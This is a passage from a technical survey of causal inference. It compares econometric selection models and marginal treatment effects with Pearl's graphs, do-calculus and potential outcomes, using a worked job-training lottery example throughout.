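The economist A. D. Roy asked in 1951 how earnings come to differ between two sectors when workers can choose where to work. Each worker has a potential income in each sector and, in the simplest version, takes the higher one. The Generalized Roy model adds costs:

Y(1) = g₁(X) + U₁

Y(0) = g₀(X) + U₀

C = g_C(Z, X) + U_C

T = 1 if Y(1) − Y(0) − C ≥ 0, and T = 0 otherwise.

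X stands for observed characteristics. The three terms written with a U stand for unobserved characteristics and are independent of X and Z. The cost C can include fees, the expense of moving house, or a dislike of classrooms. Z affects the cost but does not appear in the equations for earnings, which is the exclusion assumption of the previous section in another form. Researchers can also use the model to find a variable like Z, by looking among the things that raise or lower the cost of a choice without changing the earnings that result from it.

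A simple version of the model reproduces the training programme. Suppose the course costs every applicant 8 (thousand) in fees and lost wages without an offer and 3 with one, and applicants know what they would gain. Always-takers gain 10, so they train at either price. Compliers gain 6, so they train only at the lower price. Never-takers gain nothing, so they do not train. The types that Imbens and Angrist took as given now result from applicants' decisions, which is why the people who train are those who gain most.

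The same equations give an answer to a P4 question. If the organisers charged people with an offer a fee of 4, their cost would rise to 7, the compliers would drop out, and the share of offer-holders who train would fall from 70% to 20%. But this prediction depends on the costs, which cannot be determined from the lottery data. Any cost between 6 and 10 without an offer, and between 0 and 6 with one, would lead to the same choices and records. If the cost with an offer were 1, the fee would raise it only to 5, and no complier would drop out.

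### From choices to ranks

The economists James Heckman and Edward Vytlacil found a way to use the choice rule without knowing the costs. They assume that it can be separated into a part that depends on the offer and a part that depends on the person:

T = 1 if ζ(Z) ≥ φ(V).

In the example, ζ(Z) is minus the cost and φ(V) is minus the gain, so a high φ(V) means reluctance to train. Let F(x) be the share of applicants for whom φ(V) is at most x. Applying F to both sides preserves the inequality. The left side becomes the share of applicants who train at that value of Z, written P(Z), and the right side becomes the applicant's rank in order of reluctance, written U. The rule is now

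T = 1 if P(Z) ≥ U.

From here on, U without a subscript means this rank. It is spread evenly between 0 and 1, provided that people of the same type differ at least slightly in how keen they are. Always-takers occupy the ranks from 0 to 0.2, compliers those from 0.2 to 0.7, and never-takers the rest. P(Z) is 0.2 without an offer and 0.7 with one. An offer raises the threshold for everyone, so it cannot make anyone refuse a treatment they would otherwise take, which is why separability is equivalent to monotonicity.

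U can replace V in the earlier argument because, given T̃ and U, an applicant's decision provides no further information about her earnings. Unlike motivation, U has a known distribution and a known relation to the training rates in the records.

### The marginal treatment effect

The marginal treatment effect is the average effect among people at a given rank u, E(Y(1) − Y(0) | U = u). People at this rank would be undecided if the share in training were exactly u. In the training programme, the marginal treatment effect is 10 for ranks below 0.2, 6 for ranks from 0.2 to 0.7, and 0 for ranks above 0.7.

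Suppose the organisers could vary the terms of the offer to bring any share of applicants into the course. Mean earnings over all applicants, trained and untrained, would then change as follows.

| Share in training | Mean earnings of all applicants | Next to join | Their effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 16.2 | always-takers | 10 |
| 20% | 18.2 | compliers | 6 |
| 70% | 21.2 | never-takers | 0 |
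| 100% | 21.2 | nobody | – |

Raising the share in training from 30% to 31% would bring in another 1% of the applicants, all compliers, and raise mean earnings across all applicants by 0.06. Dividing 0.06 by the 0.01 increase in the share gives an effect of 6 for these compliers. The marginal effect at rank u is therefore the slope of mean earnings against the share in training, measured where that share is u. Heckman and Vytlacil's method of local instrumental variables estimates this slope from data.

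The other effects are averages of the marginal effect with different weights. The average effect weights all ranks equally, giving 0.2 × 10 + 0.5 × 6 + 0.3 × 0 = 5. The effect on the trained puts 44.4% of the weight on ranks below 0.2 and the rest on the compliers. The lottery estimate of 6 is the average over ranks from 0.2 to 0.7. For a ministry that wants to raise participation from 70% to 80%, the relevant effect is the one at ranks between 0.7 and 0.8, which is zero. Any of the averages would make the expansion look worthwhile.

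Economists also like the marginal effect because it depends on the applicants and not on a particular lottery. A different inducement would persuade different people to take part and produce a different complier effect, but the effect at each rank would stay the same. This holds only if people's order of reluctance is the same under both inducements, and it might well differ between a free bus pass and free childcare.

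We could trace the whole curve only with an inducement that moved participation gradually from 0% to 100%. The two ends are enough to calculate the average effect, which is 21.2 − 16.2 = 5. A randomised experiment in which everyone complied would provide those two points. The programme's lottery provides the points at 20% and 70%, and the slope between them.

### Filling the gaps with a straight line

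With only two points on the curve, an analyst can learn more by assuming the curve's shape. Brinch, Mogstad and Wiswall (2012), in *Beyond LATE with a discrete instrument*, noticed that a yes-or-no lottery provides four means rather than two, because the means for trained and untrained people can be calculated separately, with and without an offer.

| | Without an offer | With an offer |
|---|---|---|
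| Mean earnings of the trained | 30 | 24.29 |
| Mean earnings of the untrained | 15.25 | 14 |

Now assume that mean potential earnings change along a straight line as U rises, with one line for trained earnings and another for untrained:

E(Y(1) | U = u) = μ₁ + α₁(u − ½)

E(Y(0) | U = u) = μ₀ + α₀(u − ½).

When a share p of the applicants trains, the trained have ranks from 0 to p. The mean of a straight line over an interval is its value at the midpoint, here p/2, so the trained earn μ₁ + ½α₁(p − 1) on average. The untrained have ranks from p to 1, and their mean is μ₀ + ½α₀p. Each formula has two unknowns, and the table supplies two values for each, at p = 0.2 and p = 0.7. For the trained,

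μ₁ − 0.4α₁ = 30 and μ₁ − 0.15α₁ = 24.29,

so α₁ = −22.86 and μ₁ = 20.86. For the untrained, the same steps give α₀ = −5 and μ₀ = 15.75. At the middle rank, u = ½, the lines take their average values, so the average effect is μ₁ − μ₀ = 5.11. The true figure is 5.

The method appears to determine the average effect, although the previous section concluded that the records cannot do so. A comparison by type shows how the method arrives at its answer.

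| Type | Untrained, true | Untrained, line | Trained, true | Trained, line | Effect, true | Effect, line |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always-takers | 20 | 17.75 | 30 | 30 | 10 | 12.25 |
| Compliers | 16 | 16 | 22 | 22 | 6 | 6 |
| Never-takers | 14 | 14 | 14 | 12.86 | 0 | −1.14 |
| All applicants | 16.20 | 15.75 | 21.20 | 20.86 | 5 | 5.11 |

The lines pass exactly through every mean in the records, so the method always reproduces the complier effect. It fills the two cells without records by extending the lines, and both values are wrong. It overstates the always-takers' gain by 2.25 and understates the never-takers' gain by 1.14. Weighted by group size, these errors are +0.45 and −0.34, so they nearly cancel.

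They cancel only by luck. The two alternative versions of the programme described at the outset have true average effects of 8 and 3, but they produce the same records and therefore the same lines, so the estimate is still 5.11. Using quadratics instead of lines does not solve the problem. Each quadratic has three unknowns but only two values to fit, so for any assumed earnings of trained never-takers, some quadratic fits both those earnings and the records.

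Brinch and colleagues also propose a test of whether the effect is the same at every rank, in which case the complier effect would apply to everyone. The test compares how much the offer changes the mean of the trained (here −5.71) with how much it changes the mean of the untrained (−1.25), and rejects a constant effect if the two changes differ. That rejection happens to be correct for this programme, but the test also relies on straight lines. If training added 6 to everyone's earnings and untrained earnings were as in the table, the changes would be −2.86 and −1.25, and the test would wrongly reject a constant effect.

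### Family size in Norway

Brinch and colleagues applied the approach to 514,049 first-born Norwegian children to study whether having two or more siblings instead of one affects years of schooling. Parents decide how many children to have, so the researchers used two chance events: whether the second birth was twins, and whether the first two children were the same sex, which makes parents more likely to try for a third.

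The estimated effect of a larger family was 0.051 additional years of schooling in the twin comparison and 0.165 in the same-sex comparison. One explanation is that the two instruments change family size for different parents. Twins enlarge even the families that least wanted another child, so the twin instrument has no never-takers. The same-sex instrument affects parents who have a third child after two of the same sex but might have stopped at two if they had one of each.

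To let the marginal effect follow a curve, the researchers also assumed that parents' observed characteristics raise or lower the effect by the same amount at every rank. Each group of parents has its own probabilities of a third child, so under this assumption each group adds points to a common curve. They found that the effects varied in size and sign. The average effect over all families was positive and larger than the estimate from either lottery, because it puts more weight on families that were likely to have a third child anyway. The published version, *Beyond LATE with a Discrete Instrument* (Brinch, Mogstad and Wiswall, 2017), again reports effects of both signs, and adds that families act as if they knew something about their own effects.

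This is better evidence than two lines through four means, since the data can contradict parts of it. The researchers used the twin births to check the curve they had estimated from same-sex siblings. Still, extending the result from the families an instrument affects to all families depends on the assumed shape of the curve. *Marginal Treatment Effects and Monotonicity* (2024) makes this dependence precise for cases such as the random assignment of defendants to judges. An average effect calculated from marginal effects does not even require monotonicity, as long as the extrapolation beyond the observed range has the right form.

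### What a theory of choice can add

Economic theory can sometimes supply a better restriction than a shape assumed for convenience. In one of the two alternative versions of the training programme, never-takers would gain 10 from a course that costs them 3 with an offer, yet they turn it down. In the other, always-takers without an offer pay 8 for a course that has no effect on their earnings. If the course costs everyone 8 without an offer and 3 with one, and applicants know what they would gain, the choice rule excludes both versions.

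Those conditions are demanding, and the Generalized Roy model does not impose them. Its term U_C allows costs to differ between people for reasons that analysts do not record. For example, a never-taker who would earn 10 more after training, but has to look after a sick parent during the day, still follows the choice rule.

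## Graphs and do-calculus: the computer-science account

Economists make up for what the data don't show with assumptions about functions, such as a choice rule, a ranking of people by their reluctance to take a treatment, or linearity. Pearl's account requires less, because the analyst need not know the shape of any function. She states which variables directly affect which others and which may share hidden causes, and draws these statements as a graph. *Causal diagrams for empirical research* (Pearl, 1995) proposed using the graph to determine whether these assumptions are enough to identify an effect and, if so, by what formula.

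A joint distribution does not determine what an action would do, as the econometricians also found. In the 1994 paper *A Probabilistic Calculus of Actions*, Pearl (2013) adds that the effects of two separate actions do not determine the effect of doing both. Ten binary variables, each left alone, set to 0 or set to 1, give 3¹⁰ = 59,049 combinations to specify. Pearl instead describes the mechanisms that produce the variables. Each elementary action overrides one mechanism and leaves the others unchanged, so ten mechanisms cover every combination.

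### Structural causal models

A structural causal model has four parts: background variables, whose values come from outside the model; the variables the model explains; a function for each explained variable, which computes it from its direct causes; and a probability distribution over the background variables. *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2021) gives an example. Somebody rolls two dice, U₁ and U₂, and announces only their sum, X = U₁ + U₂, and their difference, Y = U₁ − U₂. The dice are the background variables, and each of the 36 possible rolls has probability 1/36. The difference is zero on six of them, so P(Y = 0) = 1/6. A listener who hears that the sum is 2 knows both dice show 1, so P(Y = 0 | X = 2) = 1.

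Pearl (2010), in *The Foundations of Causal Inference*, presents these models as a generalisation of the ones economists and social scientists used in the 1950s and 1960s. The training programme can be written as one of these models without changes. The lottery determines the offer, Z, and an applicant's background determines her motivation, V. The functions for training, T, and earnings, Y, are the f and g of the econometric account. The graph has an arrow from each direct cause to its effect: Z → T, V → T, V → Y and T → Y.

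An arrow allows for an effect, which may be zero, so the strong assumptions are the missing arrows. Leaving out an arrow from Z to Y is the exclusion assumption, and leaving out any link between Z and V assumes that the lottery was fair.

### The do-operator

The do-operator represents an intervention. To compute do(T = 1), the analyst replaces the equation T = f(Z, V) with T = 1 and leaves the rest of the model unchanged. Fixing, the econometricians' operation, keeps the original equation. Pearl (2012), in *The Do-Calculus Revisited*, defines P(y | do(t)) as the probability of Y = y in the altered model. In the dice game, do(X = 2) means announcing a sum of 2 whatever the dice show. The probability that the difference is zero stays at 1/6, whereas an honest announcement of 2 would make a zero difference certain.

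If the background variables are independent and each feeds only one function, the joint distribution is a product with one factor for each variable, given its direct causes:

P(z, v, t, y) = P(z) P(v) P(t | z, v) P(y | t, v).

Setting T to 1 removes the factor for T and puts 1 in place of t in the factor for earnings:

P(z, v, y | do(T = 1)) = P(z) P(v) P(y | T = 1, v).

This is the truncated factorisation. For the training programme, it gives mean earnings of 0.2 × 30 + 0.5 × 22 + 0.3 × 14 = 21.20 if everyone is trained. Conditioning on T = 1 keeps the factor for T, so it changes the mix of applicants.

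An analyst who observes every variable in the graph can compute the effect of any intervention in this way, provided that every combination of values occurs. Shpitser (2023) equates the formula with Robins's g-formula in *When does the ID algorithm fail?* Hidden variables such as V make the problem difficult, and the rest of Pearl's method deals with them.

### Reading independence from a graph

A graph shows every route by which an association between two variables could arise, and three patterns determine whether a route is open.

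| Pattern | Example | Ends related if the middle is unknown? | Ends related once the middle is known? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | smoking → tar in the lungs → cancer | yes | no |
| Fork | training ← motivation → earnings | yes | no |
| Collider | first die → sum ← second die | no | yes |

These answers apply to one route at a time. The collider is the surprising pattern. A roll of 3 on the first die gives no information about the second, but if we also know that the sum is 7, the second die must show 4. Knowing only that the sum is above 6 also links the dice, but more weakly. In the training programme, training is a collider between the offer and motivation, which is why the two became related among the trained applicants.

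A set of variables S blocks a path if the path contains a chain or a fork whose middle variable is in S, or a collider where neither the collider nor anything it affects is in S. If S blocks every path between two variables, whichever way the arrows point, S d-separates them (the d stands for "directional"). They are then independent given S, whatever the functions are. An analyst can check these independences in data and so can sometimes refute a graph.

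### The back-door criterion

A path that begins with an arrow into the treatment can carry an association but no effect of the treatment. Pearl calls it a back-door path. A set S satisfies the back-door criterion if it contains nothing that the treatment affects and blocks every back-door path from treatment to outcome. The adjustment formula then holds with S as the measured characteristics:

P(y | do(t)) = Σₛ P(y | t, s) P(s).

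Users of potential outcomes reach this formula by judging that ignorability holds. Pearl sees graphs as having an advantage because they replace such judgements with a formal test. The test helps when an analyst has to choose what to adjust for, because the common habit of adjusting for everything measured before treatment can make the estimate worse.

Suppose, for a different course, that half of the applicants live near the training centre and half, independently, have a relative in the trade. Anyone with either advantage attends an information evening. Of those who live near, 80% train, against 20% of the others. A relative in the trade adds 10 to earnings, and the course adds nothing. The only path between training and earnings is

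training ← living near → attending ← relative → earnings.

Attendance is a collider, so the path is closed and a raw comparison correctly gives zero. Among attendees, everyone who lives far away has a relative in the trade, compared with half of those who live near. Trained attendees are therefore less likely to have a relative in the trade (56%) than untrained ones (83%), and they earn 2.8 less. Non-attendees show no gap. Averaging over both groups gives an estimated effect of −2.1, although the course does nothing. Attendance looks like a confounder in the records because it came before training and correlates with both training and earnings. The analyst needs the graph to know not to adjust for it.

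### The three rules

The back-door criterion covers only adjustment. Do-calculus is a more general procedure for rewriting an expression with a do-operator as one that contains only observable probabilities. Its three rules apply to any disjoint sets of variables X, Y, Z and W in a graph G. G_X̅ denotes G without the arrows into X, and G_X̲ denotes G without the arrows out of X.

Rule 1 allows the analyst to add or drop an observation:

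P(y | do(x), z, w) = P(y | do(x), w) if Y ⫫ Z | X, W in G_X̅.

When X is set from outside, its usual causes no longer affect it, so the arrows into X are removed from the graph. If X and W d-separate Y from Z in the remaining graph, then observing Z provides no further information about Y once W is known.

Rule 2 allows her to exchange an intervention for an observation:

P(y | do(x), do(z), w) = P(y | do(x), z, w) if Y ⫫ Z | X, W in G_X̅Z̲.

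Deleting the arrows out of Z leaves only the back-door paths from Z to Y. If X and W block all of them, observing Z = z and setting Z = z give the same distribution for Y.

Rule 3 allows her to add or drop an intervention:

P(y | do(x), do(z), w) = P(y | do(x), w) if Y ⫫ Z | X, W in G_X̅Z̅*,

where Z* contains the members of Z that are not causes, direct or indirect, of anything in W in G_X̅. Without W, the rule simply allows her to drop an action that has no effect on Y. The restriction to Z* matters when W is a result of Z. Observing W then reveals something about what caused Z, unless somebody set Z from outside, so the arrows into Z have to stay in the test.

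Pearl proves all three rules from the definition of an intervention as the replacement of a mechanism. *Statistical Causality from a Decision-Theoretic Perspective* (2014) instead adds a variable that records whether somebody has set Z or left it alone, then derives the rules from the definition of conditional independence.

### The front-door formula

Pearl's best-known application concerns the dispute over smoking. Let T be smoking, M tar in the lungs and Y lung cancer. As the tobacco industry suggested, a genotype may cause both a craving for nicotine and cancer. The graph is T → M → Y, with the genotype pointing to T and Y. Adjustment cannot close the back-door path through the genotype because nobody has measured it. The derivation instead uses the two arrows T → M and M → Y.

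For the effect of smoking on tar, the only back-door path is T ← genotype → Y ← M. Cancer is a collider on this path and closes it, so Rule 2 gives

P(m | do(t)) = P(m | t).

For the effect of tar on cancer, the back-door path is M ← T ← genotype → Y, and smoking blocks it. The analyst splits the population by smoking, writing t′ for each possible value of T. Rule 2 replaces P(y | t′, do(m)) with P(y | t′, m). Rule 3 replaces P(t′ | do(m)) with P(t′), since tar does not affect smoking. The result is

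P(y | do(m)) = Σₜ′ P(y | t′, m) P(t′).

To combine the two effects, the analyst splits P(y | do(t)) by the level of tar:

P(y | do(t)) = Σₘ P(y | m, do(t)) P(m | do(t)).

Rule 2 turns the observation of m in P(y | m, do(t)) into an intervention, because once smoking is set from outside, no back-door path from tar to cancer remains open. Rule 3 then drops do(t), because smoking has no effect on cancer when the level of tar is held in place. This leaves P(y | do(m)), and substituting both earlier results gives the front-door formula:

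P(y | do(t)) = Σₘ P(m | t) Σₜ′ P(y | t′, m) P(t′).

Suppose, with invented numbers, that half the population smokes and that 80% of smokers and 20% of non-smokers have tar in their lungs. The risks of cancer are as follows.

| | No tar | Tar |
|---|---|---|
| Non-smokers | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Smokers | 0.5 | 0.8 |

Smokers have an overall risk of 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.74 and non-smokers have one of 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.16, so the raw gap is 0.58. To apply the formula, the analyst first averages each column over the whole population, half of whom smoke, which gives a risk of 0.3 without tar and 0.6 with it. The risk would then be 0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.54 if everyone smoked and 0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.36 if nobody did. The causal effect is the difference, 0.18. Under the formula, the other 0.40 of the raw gap is due to the genotype.

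The result holds even when nobody has measured the confounder or could name it. It also contradicts much of the older literature on experiments, which, Pearl notes, treated measurements taken between treatment and outcome as useless or harmful. *Front-door Reducibility* (2025) gives a graphical test for when a more complicated graph reduces to this pattern.

The formula depends on the missing arrow from smoking to cancer. The same data on the three recorded variables could come from a graph in which there is no such genotype and smoking also causes cancer by a route other than tar. The effect of smoking would then be the full 0.58. An epidemiologist who used the formula would therefore need biological evidence that tar is the only route.

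### Taking a result to another city

The rules also help answer the third kind of policy question in the econometric account, what a programme would do elsewhere. Pearl imagines a researcher who wants to apply the results of a randomised trial in Los Angeles to New York. The researcher adds a marker to the graph wherever a mechanism may differ between the cities, then uses the rules to find out which data she needs from each.

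If New Yorkers are older, she takes the effect at each age from the trial and weights it by New York's age distribution. The earlier calculation for a town with keener applicants did the same with motivation. Suppose instead that the cities have the same age distribution but differ in language skills, which reflect age but affect neither treatment nor outcome. The Los Angeles average then applies in New York unchanged, and reweighting by language skills would introduce an error. If the treatment changes a biomarker that in turn affects the disease, and only the biomarker's response differs between the cities, she has to measure that response in New York. In each case a variable's distribution differs between the cities, but the correct adjustment depends on the graph.

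### Completeness and its scope

In 1994 Pearl claimed only that the rules were valid and possibly complete. Two teams independently proved completeness in 2006, and one of the proofs is now available in Huang and Valtorta (2012), *Pearl's Calculus of Intervention Is Complete*. Huang and Valtorta call an effect identifiable from a graph if any two models with that graph and the same distribution of observed variables give the same effect, provided every combination of observed values has a nonzero probability. They prove that for every such effect, some sequence of the rules removes all the do-operators.

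If no sequence of rules works, there are two models with the same graph and the same data but different effects, and no statistical technique can distinguish them. Huang and Valtorta proved the theorem by showing that the rules can reproduce each step of an algorithm already known to be complete. They also found that Rule 1 is redundant, because an analyst can use Rule 2 to turn an observation into an intervention and then use Rule 3 to remove that intervention.

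With the algorithm that Shpitser describes, nobody has to search for the right sequence by hand. It breaks the effect into pieces, one for each group of variables that hidden causes tie together, and tries to identify each piece by intervening on the remaining variables one at a time. Each step only removes arrows, so it never blocks a later one, and the algorithm does not need to backtrack. Shpitser also corrects a published corollary about when the algorithm fails, which implied that if the effect of some treatments alone cannot be identified, neither can the effect of those treatments together with others. In his counterexample, the data identify the effect of setting two treatments but not that of setting only the second. The correction does not affect the algorithm or the completeness theorem.

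The theorem covers models whose only assumptions are those in the graph. An analyst who also knows that a relationship is linear, or that an offer never deters anyone, may be able to identify an effect that the algorithm correctly reports as unidentifiable from the graph alone. Heckman and Pinto object that do-calculus cannot use assumptions such as monotonicity. The standard rules also require a graph without loops, although *Causal Calculus in the Presence of Cycles, Latent Confounders and Selection Bias* (2019) extends them to graphs with loops.

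### Bounds for the training programme

In the training programme, T affects Y and the hidden V affects both. Pearl points out that when a graph contains this pattern, no formula can in general compute the effect of T on Y from the observed distribution. For example, the three versions of the programme described at the outset share this graph and produce the same records, but their average effects are 5, 8 and 3.

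The records still limit the effect if earnings have known limits, say 0 and 40. The lottery was fair, so applicants with an offer represent all applicants. Of these, 70% trained and earned 24.29 on average, which contributes 0.7 × 24.29 = 17 to E(Y(1)). The other 30% would have earned something between 0 and 40 with training, which adds between 0 and 12:

17 ≤ E(Y(1)) ≤ 29.

Applicants without an offer represent everyone too. Of these, 80% stayed untrained and earned 15.25 on average, which contributes 12.2 to E(Y(0)). The 20% who trained anyway add between 0 and 8:

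12.2 ≤ E(Y(0)) ≤ 20.2.

The average effect therefore lies between 17 − 20.2 = −3.2 and 29 − 12.2 = 16.8. (Each group also gives a range for the other mean, but those ranges are wider and do not help.)

This calculation does not assume monotonicity, and narrowing the result would require a further assumption. The effect would be −3.2 if never-takers earned nothing after training and always-takers earned 40 without it, and 16.8 if never-takers earned 40 after training and always-takers earned nothing without it. Both cases fit the records. This range includes zero, but it is half as wide as the range the same reasoning gives without the lottery, −14.7 to 25.3. With the lottery, the range would shrink to a single value if everyone complied.

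### Three levels of causal question

Pearl sorts causal questions into three levels: association, intervention and counterfactual. *A Primer on Causal Analysis* (Lattimore and Ong, 2018) illustrates them with smoking.

| Level | Question | What can answer it |
|---|---|---|
| Association (seeing) | Is lung cancer more common among smokers? | Records of who smokes and who falls ill |
| Intervention (doing) | What would a ban on cigarettes do to lung cancer? | An experiment, or records and a suitable graph |
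| Counterfactual (imagining) | What if I had not smoked for the last two years? | The functions themselves, or restrictions on them |

Bareinboim and colleagues prove that data from one level are almost never enough to answer questions at a higher one. They use "almost" in a technical sense, in which the exceptions are models whose probabilities happen to match exactly. Researchers have since used the levels to grade claims about neural networks.

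Even a perfect experiment can leave counterfactual questions unanswered. Suppose that half of patients survive with a drug and half survive without it. In one model the drug has no effect on anyone, while in another it saves half of the patients and kills the other half. Every experiment on groups of patients would give the same results under both models. But if a patient took the drug and died, she would have died anyway under the first model and survived without it under the second. Wang and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the dependence between a person's potential outcomes, which even randomised data do not reveal. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that a counterfactual question combines what happened in one world with what would have happened in another, while an expression with a single do-operator describes only one world.

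### Computing a counterfactual

An analyst with a complete structural causal model can answer a counterfactual question in three steps. She infers the unobserved inputs from what happened, changes the equation the question is about, and recomputes the outcome with the inferred inputs.

Take an applicant with an offer who trained, and whose earnings the organisers failed to record. What would she have earned without training?

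1. Infer. Of the applicants with an offer who train, 2/7 are always-takers and 5/7 are compliers, so these are her chances of being each type.
2. Change. Replace the equation for training with T = 0.
3. Recompute. Her expected earnings are 2/7 × 20 + 5/7 × 16 = 17.14.

With training, her expected earnings are 24.29, so the course raised them by 7.14. Average earnings if nobody were trained, 16.20, would be the wrong baseline for her, because that average includes never-takers and she is certainly not one.

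To find what she would have earned without the offer, the analyst changes a different equation, setting Z = 0 and letting the applicant decide for herself whether to train. An always-taker would still have trained and earned 30, while a complier would not have trained and would have earned 16. Her expected earnings without the offer are therefore 2/7 × 30 + 5/7 × 16 = 20, which is more than her expected earnings without the course.

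The steps are mechanical, but they require the functions, including the earnings of untrained always-takers, which no record contains. In the version of the programme where training has no effect on always-takers, the answer to the question about training rises from 17.14 to 20. *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (2026) makes the general point that a complete model determines every counterfactual probability but provides neither a formula for computing it from data nor an experiment for measuring it. In 2025, Correa and Bareinboim published rules for manipulating counterfactual probabilities when the analyst has only a graph. *On Transportability for Structural Causal Bandits* (2025) describes their test for independence, which uses a larger graph that represents several hypothetical worlds at once.

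## How far the three accounts translate into one another

Each account has its own description of an exogenous intervention, a change made to a variable from outside the system, independently of the variable's usual causes.

| | Potential outcomes | Structural functions | Graphs and do-calculus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic object | Y(t) for each unit | A function such as Y = g(T, V) | A structural causal model and its graph |
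| Exogenous intervention | Someone assigns treatment t, whatever the unit would have chosen | T takes the value t in the equations it feeds, and keeps its own equation | do(T = t) deletes the equation for T |
| Link between observed and hypothetical outcomes | Consistency: Y = Y(T) | Autonomy: g stays the same when T is set from outside | Removing the arrows into T leaves every other mechanism unchanged |
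| Absence of confounding | T is independent of Y(t) given X | Given X, the unobserved causes of T are independent of those of Y | X blocks every back-door path from T to Y |

The last two rows draw on a comparison by Wang and colleagues, who add that such assumptions differ in scope. Ignorability concerns the effect of one treatment on one outcome, whereas assuming that all unobserved causes in a system are independent of one another lets an analyst identify the effect of every intervention in it.

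Cinelli and colleagues call structural equations and potential outcomes formally equivalent "under some common assumptions". Pearl has made the stronger claim that a theorem in one framework is a theorem in the other. Markus argued in 2021 that the equivalence is at most weak, because the usual comparison leaves out whatever structural models cannot represent. In *Comparing Causal Frameworks* (2023), Ibeling and Icard worked out the assumptions under which the equivalence holds.

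### From functions to potential outcomes

In the econometric account, the potential outcome Y(t) is g(t, V). Substituting z for the offer in the same way gives T(z) = f(z, V), and combining the two gives an applicant's earnings when only her offer is set:

Y(T(z)) = g(f(z, V), V).

A complier trains only with an offer, so this is 22 with an offer and 16 without one. Let Y(z, t) be earnings when the offer is set to z and training is set to t. The function g does not take the offer as an input, so Y(z, t) is the same for every z, as exclusion requires.

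Consistency also follows, because observed earnings are g(T, V), which equals g(t, V) whenever T = t. But this replaces the assumption of consistency with the assumption that g is autonomous. Wang and colleagues warn that giving a treatment may change g, for example by altering how patients behave or report their outcomes.

### From potential outcomes to functions

The reverse construction, which Robins and Richardson formalised, makes each person's potential outcomes her background variable. For an always-taker, this variable lists her choice to train with or without an offer, and her earnings of 20 without training and 30 with it. The function for earnings then looks up the amount listed for the treatment she receives. This construction reproduces every potential outcome but adds no knowledge of how earnings come about, so it does not help predict the effect of an untried policy.

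Even this construction requires potential outcomes that fit together. Ibeling and Icard treat a potential-outcomes model as a table with a row for each unit and a column for each potential outcome. They prove that a structural causal model can represent the table if and only if someone could extend it to cover every possible intervention while obeying two rules:

- **Composition.** Setting a variable to the value it would have taken anyway changes nothing else. If a complier with an offer would train and earn 22, ordering her to train as well leaves her earnings at 22. Consistency is the special case in which nothing else has been set.
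- **Reversibility.** Suppose that setting shop A's price to 10 would make shop B charge 8, and setting B's price to 8 would make A charge 10. Then B charges 8 when nobody sets either price.

The second rule reflects Ibeling and Icard's requirement that a structural model have exactly one solution under each intervention. They know of no use of this rule in the potential-outcomes literature. The extended table must also have columns for interventions that followers of Holland would reject, such as changing a person's sex. Ibeling and Icard consider this harmless because it only has to be possible to fill in the columns without contradiction.

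Tables can break the rules when their variables are too coarse. Suppose a patient takes 300 mg of aspirin and still has a headache, but would have had none after 600 mg. An analyst records only whether patients took aspirin, and uses a trial of 600 mg to fill in the column "headache if she takes aspirin". The patient's row then shows that she took aspirin and had a headache, but would have no headache if she took aspirin. Recording the dose removes the contradiction.

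Ibeling and Icard prove that any table of potential outcomes, even one that no structural model can represent, is a simplified version of a more detailed table that a structural model can represent. They call this relation causal abstraction, meaning that interventions in the simplified version match interventions in the detailed one. The theorem guarantees only that a suitable detailed table exists, so an analyst with a contradictory table still has to find out which detail is missing.

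### An unstated step in the lottery estimate

The difference between the frameworks affects even Imbens and Angrist's result, which uses a lottery to estimate the average effect of training on compliers. Under the exclusion assumption, Y(0, t) = Y(1, t), so the offer of training doesn't affect earnings once training is set. But without further assumptions, a table of potential outcomes has a separate column for Y(t), earnings when only training is set, and its values could differ from those of Y(0, t) and Y(1, t).

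Ibeling and Icard construct a family of such tables for a yes-or-no outcome. In each table, everyone is a complier, exclusion and monotonicity hold, and the lottery estimate is 0.5. Yet the average of Y(1) − Y(0) ranges from 0.5 to 0.75 across the family, and no experiment could tell the tables apart.

The missing assumption is that Y(t) = Y(1, t), which Angrist, Imbens and Rubin had introduced as notation. It follows from exclusion and composition. When only training is set, the offer still has some value. By composition, setting the offer to that value doesn't change the outcome, and by exclusion, switching it to the other value doesn't either. Hardly anyone would dispute the equality for a real lottery, but an analyst who starts from potential outcomes has to assume it, whereas it holds automatically for one who starts from structural functions.

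### One graph, many sets of functions

If the background variables are independent, structural functions imply a single causal graph, with one distribution for each intervention. Some set of structural functions can always reproduce such a graph and its distributions, but that set is not unique, as with the two models of a drug that predicted the same results for every experiment.

Suppose 60% of people would find work with training and 40% without it. To write this as a function, let U be a random number spread evenly between 0 and 1, and let the function use U to determine who works. Many functions fit these percentages, including the following two.

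| Value of U | Model A, untrained | Model A, trained | Model B, untrained | Model B, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.4 | works | works | no work | works |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | no work | works | no work | works |
| 0.6 to 1 | no work | no work | works | no work |

Both models have the same graph and predict the same result for every experiment, with training raising employment by 20 percentage points on average. In model A, training gets 20% of people a job and causes nobody to lose one. In model B, it gets 60% a job and causes the other 40% to lose theirs. If a trained person has a job, the probability that she would have had one without training is two-thirds under model A and zero under model B.

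Writing a graph as functions with independent background variables also adds assumptions. Wang and colleagues count them for a binary characteristic X, treatment T and outcome Y. Each person then has seven binary entries: X itself, her treatment at each level of X, and her outcome at each combination of X and T. Their joint distribution has 2⁷ − 1 = 127 free probabilities. Ignorability reduces this number to 123. Independent background variables reduce it to 19, with 1 for X, 3 for the two treatment entries and 15 for the four outcome entries. Identifying the average effect requires none of these 104 additional restrictions, and most of them connect different hypothetical situations in ways that no experiment can test.

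Ibeling and Icard translate graphs into statements about potential outcomes. A missing arrow becomes an exclusion restriction, and the absence of a shared hidden cause becomes an independence. They prove that these statements, together with the general rules for structural models, imply everything that the graph implies, including the results of do-calculus and any bounds. Their proof covers graphs whose variables can be divided into separate groups, so that two variables share a hidden cause exactly when they are in the same group. It covers the training programme, because only training and earnings share a hidden cause. It does not cover a graph in which A and B share a hidden cause, and B and C share one, but A and C do not.

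### Single-world intervention graphs

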